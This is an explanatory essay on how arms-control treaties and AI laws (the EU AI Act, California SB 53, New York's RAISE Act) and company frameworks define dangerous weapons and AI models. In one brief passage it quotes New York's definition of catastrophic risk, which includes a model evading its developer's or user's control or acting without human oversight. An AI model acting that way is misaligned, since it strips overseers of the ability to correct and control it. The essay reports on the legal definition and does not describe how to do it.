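The CFE Treaty applied only as far east as the Ural Mountains. When governments exchanged data in November 1990, Soviet diplomats said the army had sent about 8,000 tanks and thousands of other items to Asian units or to depots beyond the Urals. The number of Soviet units and sites open to inspection fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. A congressional report, published in the Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*, attributed the transfers partly to withdrawals that Moscow had already announced or agreed with its neighbours, and partly to a wish to avoid destroying the equipment. A British minister, quoted in Hansard (1991), said the stockpiling was a cause for concern but "not illegal under the treaty".

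The Soviet high command had also transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and set up new coastal defence forces. These forces held 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery. Soviet diplomats then argued that the treaty did not cover naval units, and that the same tanks therefore no longer counted. They also claimed that about 1,700 armoured carriers in the Strategic Rocket Forces were for internal security, trying to use an exception based on purpose in a treaty otherwise based on counting.

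The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet reading, and several suspended ratification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American government commentary, the Soviet Union did not formally give up its interpretation in the settlement of June 1991, but made a legally binding promise to offset the naval units' equipment with equal reductions, half of them within Europe. For the units' 933 tanks, Soviet negotiators agreed to 467 reductions there. Moscow also pledged to destroy or convert 14,500 items east of the Urals by the end of 1995, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

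The settlement let the Soviet Union exclude 753 armoured carriers from the count by replacing the seats on one side of each with welded ammunition racks. The modified carriers were then "look-alikes", which the treaty did not limit because they could not carry a combat infantry squad.

These disputes show that definitions based on countable things invite evasion just outside what they cover, but also help others notice it. Foreign officials doubted the Soviet figures within days because they could compare them with earlier data and their own estimates. If the 1932 conference had banned "offensive" tanks, each government could have denied that its own tanks were offensive, and counting them could not have proved it wrong.

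The treaty ended for other reasons. Its ceilings applied to two alliances, and one of them dissolved in 1991. Governments signed an adapted version in 1999, but it never came into force (Lippert 2025, *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe*). Russia suspended its participation in 2007, announced in 2015 that it would stop attending the treaty's consultative group, and withdrew on 7 November 2023 (Meduza 2023, *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*). The United States suspended its obligations from 7 December. Sullivan (2023), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, attributed the suspension to a fundamental change of circumstances, not to the treaty's definitions.

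### Warships built to the limit

A threshold between restricted and unrestricted weapons can encourage countries to build right up to it, as the naval treaties did. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited each navy's capital ships, which it defined as warships other than aircraft carriers that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns over 8 inches. Navies could build as many smaller warships as they liked. According to the reference site American Foreign Relations, admirals rushed to build cruisers just below 10,000 tons. A navy that would have been content with 7,000-ton cruisers had to expect its rivals to build up to the limit, so it had a reason to do the same.

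Britain and the United States tried to limit cruisers at Geneva in 1927. They agreed on equality but could not define it, because the Americans wanted fewer, larger cruisers with 8-inch guns and the British wanted more small ones with 6-inch guns. The London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well, closing the gap below the threshold after eight years.

The pocket battleship *Deutschland* and its two sister ships exploited a different gap, because the Treaty of Versailles limited their tonnage but not the calibre of their guns. Designers saved weight by welding the hulls, and gave each ship six 11-inch guns. The ships could outgun any cruiser and outrun most battleships. Their guns alone would have made them capital ships under the Washington treaty, but Germany was not a party. Using gun calibre as a second proxy would therefore have caught ships that tonnage alone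 did not. The Germans also cheated on the tonnage, since even the first ship displaced somewhat more than its official 10,000 tons.

### From a capability to a speed limit

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 also restricted a capability. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against long-range nuclear missiles, because each would probably have built more missiles to overcome the other's defences. They allowed defences against shorter-range missiles, known as theatre defences, as long as neither side gave them "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or tested them "in an ABM mode". But the treaty did not define a strategic missile or an ABM-mode test, as the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains.

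The two governments originally treated a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 km as strategic. By the 1990s China had a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 km. A defence designed to stop the Chinese missile might therefore have fallen under the treaty, even if it could do little against modern strategic missiles.

Both governments proposed figures that suited them. The United States wanted an interceptor to count as an ABM weapon only if it had a demonstrated ability to destroy a target moving faster than 5 km per second. The Chinese missile reached about that speed and strategic missiles reached at least 7 km per second, so the rule left room for the theatre defences that the United States wanted. Russia feared for its nuclear deterrent and proposed a target speed of 3 km per second. It also rejected the requirement of a demonstration, because a system might have an ability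 that nobody had tested.

Russia also proposed counting any interceptor faster than 3 km per second as an ABM weapon. The United States refused because the rule would have covered its navy's main design, which reached between 4 and 4.8 km per second, though not its army's, which reached about 2.8. In September 1997 the two sides agreed to treat slow and fast interceptors differently.

| Interceptor speed | Limits on test targets | Status under the ABM Treaty |
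|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 km per second | No faster than 5 km per second, with a range of no more than 3,500 km | Complies |
| Above 3 km per second | The same, with a ban on interceptors based in space | Each country decides whether its own system complies |

The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement Relating to the Treaty* (1997) also settles details that a government might otherwise have exploited. It specifies that speeds are relative to the Earth, and that a missile tested even once against a ballistic target counts as an interceptor in all its launches, so a government could not relabel it later.

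These figures were much clearer than "capabilities", but they set a narrower test. A slow interceptor that could stop a strategic missile would comply as long as nobody tested it against a target above the limits. The two governments postponed the dispute over faster interceptors by letting each side judge its own. They also agreed to exchange information to reassure Russia. President Clinton had not sent the agreements to the Senate by April 2000, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, so the limits never came into force.

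### What each method needed in order to hold

| Method | What it needed | Where it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, for chemicals | Lawful uses that need recognisably different types or quantities, and inspectors to check them | Large lawful stocks can hide small diversions |
| Act, for aggression | A trusted account of who acted first | Governments controlled the investigations |
| Countable features, for tanks, guns and ships | Agreed measurements, reliable data, and rules for weapons just outside the limits | Equipment moved beyond the Urals or to the navy; cruisers just under 10,000 tons |
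| Test limits, for missile defences | Tests that reveal what a system can do | Untested abilities, and fast interceptors that each side judged for itself |

Every method also depended on governments still wanting the limits, and inspection could not replace that willingness. Burns and Urquidi compared the arms agreements of 1919 to 1939 and found more violations of the agreements with elaborate inspection than of those without it. The victors had imposed the most closely inspected agreements on defeated countries, while states had negotiated most of the others freely, so Burns and Urquidi did not conclude that inspection encouraged cheating.

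The naval treaties had no inspectors. Governments apparently relied on their naval attachés, and from 1936 they also promised to exchange details of each new ship at least four months before starting to build it. Burns and Urquidi thought the parties had honoured these treaties, and thought the same of Germany's naval agreement with Britain. They were too generous to Germany, whose battleship *Bismarck* displaced about 41,000 tons, not the 35,000 it had announced. But Japan ended the wider system openly after Britain and the United States refused it naval equality, and the limits expired on 31 December 1936.

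Lippert argues that most agreements of this kind preserve the existing balance of forces, because a state with any alternative will not make large cuts while its rival makes none. The 1990 treaty required larger cuts from the Warsaw Pact than from NATO, but the Soviet Union was already withdrawing from central Europe. In 1932 France had the advantage over Germany and no comparable reason to give it up, so better definitions alone would probably not have saved the conference.

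## Defining dangerous AI by computing power and capability

In 1997 the ABM negotiators gave up on defining "capabilities" and settled for speeds that both sides could measure. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, refers to capabilities but adds a numerical threshold to help officials recognise them. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, apply to those with "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these as matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations.

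### The European presumption

A model above the line is still legal, but its provider must test it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and must reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Systemic risks are those specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and companies had a year to comply, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The EU amended other parts of the act in 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July in the European Commission's *Article 51* still sets the presumption at 10²⁵.

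The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must prove this, and the model stays in the class if the Commission rejects the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists criteria including the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the quality or size of the training data, and the computing power. The website EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists the others, which include test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of users. The act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least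 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A popular model could therefore meet this criterion without being especially capable, although the Commission would still have to decide whether to designate it.

### California and New York

American rules set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden adopted that figure in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California then used the same figure in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

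SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which have annual gross revenues above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on each new model that covers details such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A large developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments.

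New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after lawmakers had agreed to change it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. These dropped the cost test and, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, defined large developers by revenue instead of computing. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

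The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification towards the 10²⁶. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers. The text also defines the danger. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

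- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Computing power and revenue determine which companies the law covers as large developers, but the legislature left those companies to decide how capable a model must be to create such a risk and which abilities require safeguards. Each must set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain how it tests for them. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including when a company breaks its own framework.

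Federal law could still override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so opponents of the state laws also turned to Congress:

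- In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- In July they reworked it as the FRONTIER Act, which would override less state law. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders against a developer when a catastrophe was imminent, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors.
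- In September a Senate draft proposed to give the federal government power to block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described it as still under negotiation.

### Capability thresholds set by the companies

Three leading developers published capability thresholds before any state required them: Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. The 2025 versions of all three documents included thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for AI that could speed up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had thresholds for cyberattacks. The table gives each company's first threshold for these weapons.

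| Company and version | Ability | Safeguard it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Stronger protection against theft of the model, and measures to block this kind of misuse |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("High") | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Security controls, and safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release |
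| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Stronger security, and a reasoned case before general release that the remaining risk is acceptable |

OpenAI also had a "Critical" level for models with more dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of biological threat. Models at that level needed safeguards during development as well as before release.

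All these thresholds compare what people can do with the model and without it. A textbook answer about a virus is therefore little evidence that the model is dangerous if anyone can find the same answer in a library. Companies look for the difference by testing models on expert questions, having specialists probe them and running trials with volunteers. In one trial, described in Anthropic's May 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude scored 63 per cent.

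Making a weapon takes materials, equipment and manual skill as well as a written plan, and no company can ethically test the whole process. Anthropic said it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI gave similar reasons in July 2025 when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological threats. Google DeepMind set an alert level below each threshold to give itself time to prepare. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed the alert level for cyberattacks in 2025, but the company judged that the model had not reached the threshold.

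This caution is reasonable because it is easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. A model may fail a test because the testers phrased their questions badly or withheld a useful tool. Russia had made the same point about missile defences when it refused to count only demonstrated abilities. But a company that acts whenever it cannot rule out danger still has to decide how much evidence would rule it out.

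Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, and began to rely more on periodic reports in which it argues that the overall risk is acceptable. A company can change its own definition of dangerous AI much faster than a legislature can change a statute. New York's law allows large developers to make such changes, but requires them to publish any material change and the reasons for it within thirty days.

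### One model under each definition

Suppose a firm with annual revenue of $200 million trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and offers it in Europe, California and New York. The model has 400 billion parameters and learns from 21 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

*6 × 400 billion × 21 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²⁵*

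Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would finish the job in about 145 days. At $2 an hour per chip, this would cost about $70 million.

| Definition | Is the model covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU presumption | Yes, unless the firm rebuts it | Five times the 10²⁵ line |
| California | No | Half the 10²⁶ line |
| New York, original act | No | Below 10²⁶ and below $100 million |
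| New York, as amended | No | Half the 10²⁶ line |
| Company capability thresholds | Unknown before testing | Depends on what the model can do, and binds only a firm that adopts them |

The firm can do this calculation before it switches on the chips, so it already knows it will have to notify the Commission. Its best argument for an exemption in Europe would be that the leading models have become much more capable than its own. This might show that its model no longer matches the most advanced ones, but the firm still has to persuade the Commission that the model presents no systemic risk.

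In the United States, the firm's classification could change after initial training. If the firm used another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and it would become a frontier developer. It would have to produce a transparency report on the model but not a risk framework, because its revenue is below $500 million. If a company with revenue of $5 billion then bought the firm, the New York law would count their revenues together, and the firm would become a large developer even though the model had not changed.

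The legal results in the table would be the same whether the model was harmless or could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Even with the dangerous model, the firm would have no obligations under the two American laws. In Europe it would have to assess and reduce the risk, but so would a firm with a harmless model unless it got an exemption.

### The case for starting with computing power

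Supporters of compute thresholds accept that computing power is an imperfect sign of danger. In the best-known defense of these thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use training compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer attention, but not as the only basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

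Computing power suits this role because developers have to plan and pay for it. A company about to spend $70 million on chips knows roughly how many operations it is buying, but may not know what the model can do until training ends. A regulator can therefore ask for a risk plan before the model exists. An outsider can also check the number of operations against the number of chips, the time they ran and the electricity bill, without seeing the model or its training data.

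The filter also usually excludes small developers, such as a university laboratory or a start-up that adapts an existing model, because training above 10²⁵ FLOP costs millions of dollars. More computing power generally produces more capable models. Researchers have found that models predict text better, in a fairly regular way, as developers increase parameters, data and computing power together.

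If the threshold is only a filter, missing a dangerous model is worse than covering a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some extra testing and paperwork, but a dangerous model below it may be released without anyone outside the company examining it. Supporters therefore care more about how many dangerous models are below the threshold than about how many harmless ones are above it. They also have an easier task than the delegates of 1932, because a company whose model is above the threshold keeps it. The CFE Treaty could set a low threshold for artillery for much the same reason.

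### More models above the line, and more ability below it

When EU negotiators agreed on the 10²⁵ threshold in December 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than thirty. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. Epoch put only a few models above 10²⁶ in 2025, including xAI's Grok 4 at roughly 5 × 10²⁶. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, makes the same point about SB 53 and notes that California must review its definitions every year.

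Meanwhile, models below the line have become more capable. V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula therefore gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European line and perhaps a sixth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's best released reasoning model in mathematics and programming. Even within one company, more computing power no longer reliably meant a better model. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5, although Epoch estimated that it took less compute to train.

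Better algorithms explain part of this change. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the halving time could plausibly be anywhere from five to fourteen months. If the eight-month rate continued, a developer in mid-2026 could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2024 using 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after three halvings. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, which doesn't show whether they can help someone make a weapon.

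The drift may also be slower for small models than this average implies. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that most of the gains they could explain came from changes that help more as models grow. This supports watching the largest models first, but DeepSeek's results show that a model below the European threshold can still be nearly as capable as the best models.

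The standard reply is to change the threshold, and the EU act requires the Commission to do so when necessary. But the right direction depends on what the law is meant to cover. A threshold for the most advanced models should rise as developers build bigger ones, while a threshold for any model that could help kill fifty people should fall as developers learn to produce that ability with less computing power. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise its threshold. California and New York define catastrophe by a fixed number of casualties or amount of damage, which is a reason to lower theirs. However, New York would cover more and more harmless models as it lowered its threshold, and the EU, by raising its own, could miss a model that remained dangerous after its rivals had overtaken it.

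Supporters answer that better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), argued that these companies will usually discover a new ability first, and others will reproduce it later at lower cost. A threshold that covers the leading companies can therefore give society a warning and time to prepare. This works well for models that find software flaws, because the software's owners can repair the flaws before cheaper models appear. It works less well for biological weapons if defences take longer to build than the cheaper models do.

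### Distillation, specialised models and thinking time

Distillation lets a developer copy an ability with even less computing power. The developer trains a small student model on the answers of a larger teacher model, so the student does not have to learn everything from raw data. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of its R1 model, to train several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters outscored OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and programming tests. A law that counts only the operations used to train the student will leave out most of the computing power behind its abilities.

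Lawmakers have tried to include some of that computing power. The original RAISE bill defined knowledge distillation and covered models distilled from frontier models if training them cost more than $5 million in computing (New York State Senate). The amended act has no such definition. In Europe, the Commission's guidelines add the original model's compute to that of a distilled version to determine whether the distilled version counts as a general-purpose model (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This determines whether the basic rules apply, and the threshold is lower than the one for systemic risk. The preamble to the EU AI Act also counts the computing power a developer uses to generate artificial training data, but a firm may not know how much computing power a rival used for the model whose answers it copied.

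A student model's teacher will often be above the compute threshold, so the teacher's developer may already have tested the abilities that the student inherits. But the student may not inherit the teacher's safeguards. The teacher's developer may block dangerous questions on its own servers, while the student's developer lets anyone download the model and run it without those checks. In Europe, the Commission can still designate the student based on its test results. California and New York have no equivalent power, so a student trained with less than 10²⁶ operations stays outside their laws however well it performs.

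A single computing threshold can miss models for biology. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. Biden's executive order had set a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The EU criteria for designation also mention biological sequences, but they apply only to general-purpose models. Separate thresholds would work better than a single figure for all models, provided officials know in advance which kinds of data need one.

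Developers can also improve results after training by using more computing power when the model answers. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and choose the best attempt. In December 2024 the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzle test reported that a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent in an efficient setting and 87.5 per cent when it used about 172 times as much computing power to answer. Its training compute was the same in both cases. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if developers rely more on this method, a training-compute threshold will be a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

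Supporters can reply that the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length counts as training in New York, and that evaluators can test the model with a large computing budget before its release. The cost also limits some misuse. A fraudster who needs a million messages cannot pay 172 times the normal price for each, but someone who needs a single working cyberattack might pay it. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can notice such heavy use and stop it, but once people can download the model, they choose how much computing power to use for each answer.

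## Defining dangerous AI by its use or its developer

A training-compute threshold treats a model the same way whether a company sells it to write birthday cards or to choose whom to hire. The EU AI Act also contains a function-based definition that distinguishes between these uses. Its rules for AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models, depend mainly on what each system is for.

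### From intended purpose to legal class

The act distinguishes the provider, which builds and markets a system, from the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. Officials look for that purpose in the provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documents, so they do not have to guess what the provider was thinking. A foreseeable misuse falls outside the intended purpose by definition.

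A provider classifies a system in five steps:

1. It checks that the product is an AI system, meaning roughly that the product infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
2. It checks whether Article 5 prohibits the system.
3. It checks whether the system is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess under EU safety law, as with some medical devices. If so, the system is high-risk.
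4. It checks whether the intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. If so, the system is high-risk unless it qualifies for an exemption.
5. It checks for transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The act leaves most other systems alone.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans systems that manipulate people through subliminal techniques, exploit vulnerable groups or give people social scores that lead to unfair treatment. Some of the bans depend on the setting. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, the same software is usually high-risk but legal. Whether a system counts as high-risk also depends on how it is used. A border gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is not high-risk. According to the European Commission, it becomes a high-risk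 identification system if it also compares the face with a criminal database.

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the listed uses count. For example, an accounting firm's AI system for detecting money laundering does not fall under law enforcement, because the firm is meeting its own legal duties and not acting for the police. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses without a new act of parliament.

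High-risk systems are legal, but providers must reduce the risks and make sure that the systems work accurately and allow human oversight. These risks are to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Most are much smaller in scale than the catastrophes that the California and New York laws describe.

### The exemption that providers apply to themselves

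Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that its own system is not high-risk if the system meets one of four conditions, even though Annex III lists the use.

| Condition | Example from the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade the child would enter |
| It improves the result of work a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in a completed document |
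| It detects patterns in past decisions and does not replace human judgment | Checking anonymous records of past hiring for bias |
| It prepares for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer needs |

The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly, because the system must not materially influence the decision. A system can never qualify if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them, for instance by predicting their job performance or reliability. A provider also cannot escape the high-risk class just by requiring a person to approve each result.

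The provider makes this judgment without prior approval. Under the draft guidelines, it must write down its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the written assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. They also treat several tools as one system if the tools jointly shape a decision, so a provider gains nothing by splitting a ranking program into parts that look harmless.

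Some exempt tools differ little from high-risk ones. The European Commission would exempt a tool that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search. It classes a tool as high-risk if it searches CV databases using a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. But a recruiter who searches the exempt tool's database for engineers with five years' experience also ends up with something like a shortlist.

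### A later timetable

The Commission was supposed to publish its guidance by 2 February 2026, six months before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It published a draft on 19 May. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 businesses were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause, and that the missing guidance helped speed up a change in the law. That change, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the new dates.

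| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the act. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidance by the end of 2026.

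### One language model in three products

A company could sell one language model, with identical parameters, as a general chat assistant, a tool that ranks job applicants, and a tool that drafts letters. Under the draft guidelines, each product's class depends on how the company presents it.

| Product and presentation | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for employers | High-risk | It evaluates candidates for jobs |
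| Drafts sales letters | Not high-risk | Annex III does not list this use |
| Drafts emails confirming that an application has arrived | Exempt | It works in recruitment, but the task is narrow and procedural |
| Chats "about anything", with no limits on use | High-risk | The broad description includes hiring and other listed uses |
| Chats, with high-risk uses clearly excluded in all materials | Not high-risk, but must tell users that it is an AI | Its purpose includes no listed use |

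The ranking tool stays high-risk even if a recruiter reads every CV and can overrule it. A small addition could make the letter tool high-risk too. If it also decided which applicants to invite to interview, it would be selecting candidates. The draft guidelines make a similar distinction for job advertisements. A tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but one that works out the required qualifications itself is high-risk, because it affects who can get the job.

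Who controls the tool also matters. An employment agency's program that recommends vacancies to job seekers is on the high-risk list, whereas a program that ranks vacancies for a job seeker and shows the results to nobody else is not. The two may do nearly the same calculation, but the agency's program influences which jobs people hear about, while the job seeker chose to use the other program and can ignore it.

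### Attempts to classify real systems

Several groups have tried to sort existing products into the act's classes. In Hauer, Krafft and colleagues' *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), computer scientists and a lawyer classified AI products and projects in Germany under the act's first draft. They estimated that the draft would regulate about 30 per cent of these, but they often could not tell whether a provision applied. Some high-risk cases were obvious only to the computer scientists, and others only to the lawyer.

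The German organisation appliedAI examined more than 100 AI systems that companies used for tasks such as recruitment and production, and classified them under the drafts of the EU AI Act being negotiated in early 2023. It rated 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40 per cent (appliedAI, *AI Act*, 2023). The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. Many of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

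The largest study of the final act is the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, which covers 628 German AI start-ups. Software collected descriptions of 2,451 uses from public sources, mainly the companies' websites. Five language models then voted on the class of each use, two people checked the results, and each start-up received the class of its riskiest use. The reviewers could not classify 69 start-ups, or 11 per cent. Of the other 559, they found:

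- 142 high-risk (25.4 per cent);
- 147 with transparency duties only (26.3 per cent);
- 270 low-risk (48.3 per cent);
- none with a prohibited system.

The Commission predicted in 2021 that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. The institute concluded that this was too low for German start-ups, but it classified each start-up by its riskiest application instead of counting applications. Suppose ten start-ups sell four applications each, and three of the start-ups have one high-risk application. Then 30 per cent of the start-ups are high-risk, but only three of the forty applications, or 7.5 per cent. The institute also ignored the exemption in Article 6(3), because no official guidance on it existed yet, and this too makes the high-risk share look larger.

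The reviewers' uncertainty often came from a missing fact that the provider or the customer would know. Software that monitors batteries might be high-risk if it has a safety function in critical infrastructure, but the reviewers could not tell from the website where customers used it. Clearer descriptions would not resolve every case, because the reviewers also found parts of the law ambiguous. Scheduling software, for example, may be low-risk if it plans shifts from expected customer numbers, but can easily become high-risk if it uses individual workers' characteristics.

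The share of unclear cases fell from 40 per cent in the 2023 study to 11 per cent in the later one, but this does not prove that the law became clearer, because the samples and methods differed. The reviewers in the later study also saw the language models' answers before giving their own, which may have made them more confident. They still overruled the models at times, including on 49 start-ups that the models had labelled high-risk and the reviewers judged low-risk.

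### Why the use may matter more than the model

In many of the cases on the EU's list, the harm comes from a decision and depends little on the size of the model. If a ranking tool marks down applicants with disabilities, they lose the same jobs whether the tool took 10²² or 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A compute threshold would miss the tool trained with less compute. A list of uses also does not go out of date when developers learn to train models more efficiently, and it allows the same model to be used for harmless work such as drafting sales letters.

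Officials can also check a product's purpose without examining the model. A provider might describe its product as a "document organiser" but send recruiters a brochure promising the "top five candidates" for every vacancy. The brochure, sales contracts and instructions are evidence of what the product is for. This approach resembles the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the evidence for software is weaker in that inspectors cannot easily see what a customer types into a chat window after the sale.

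### General-purpose systems and narrow descriptions

A chat assistant has no single purpose. The same person may use it to plan a holiday, explain a contract and compare two job applicants. The appliedAI Institute concluded from its study of start-ups that the act's assumption of one intended purpose for each use "might not always hold".

Providers also have a financial reason to describe their products narrowly. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year to comply with the high-risk rules for one product. It costs almost nothing to add a sentence to the terms of service that forbids customers from using the product for hiring.

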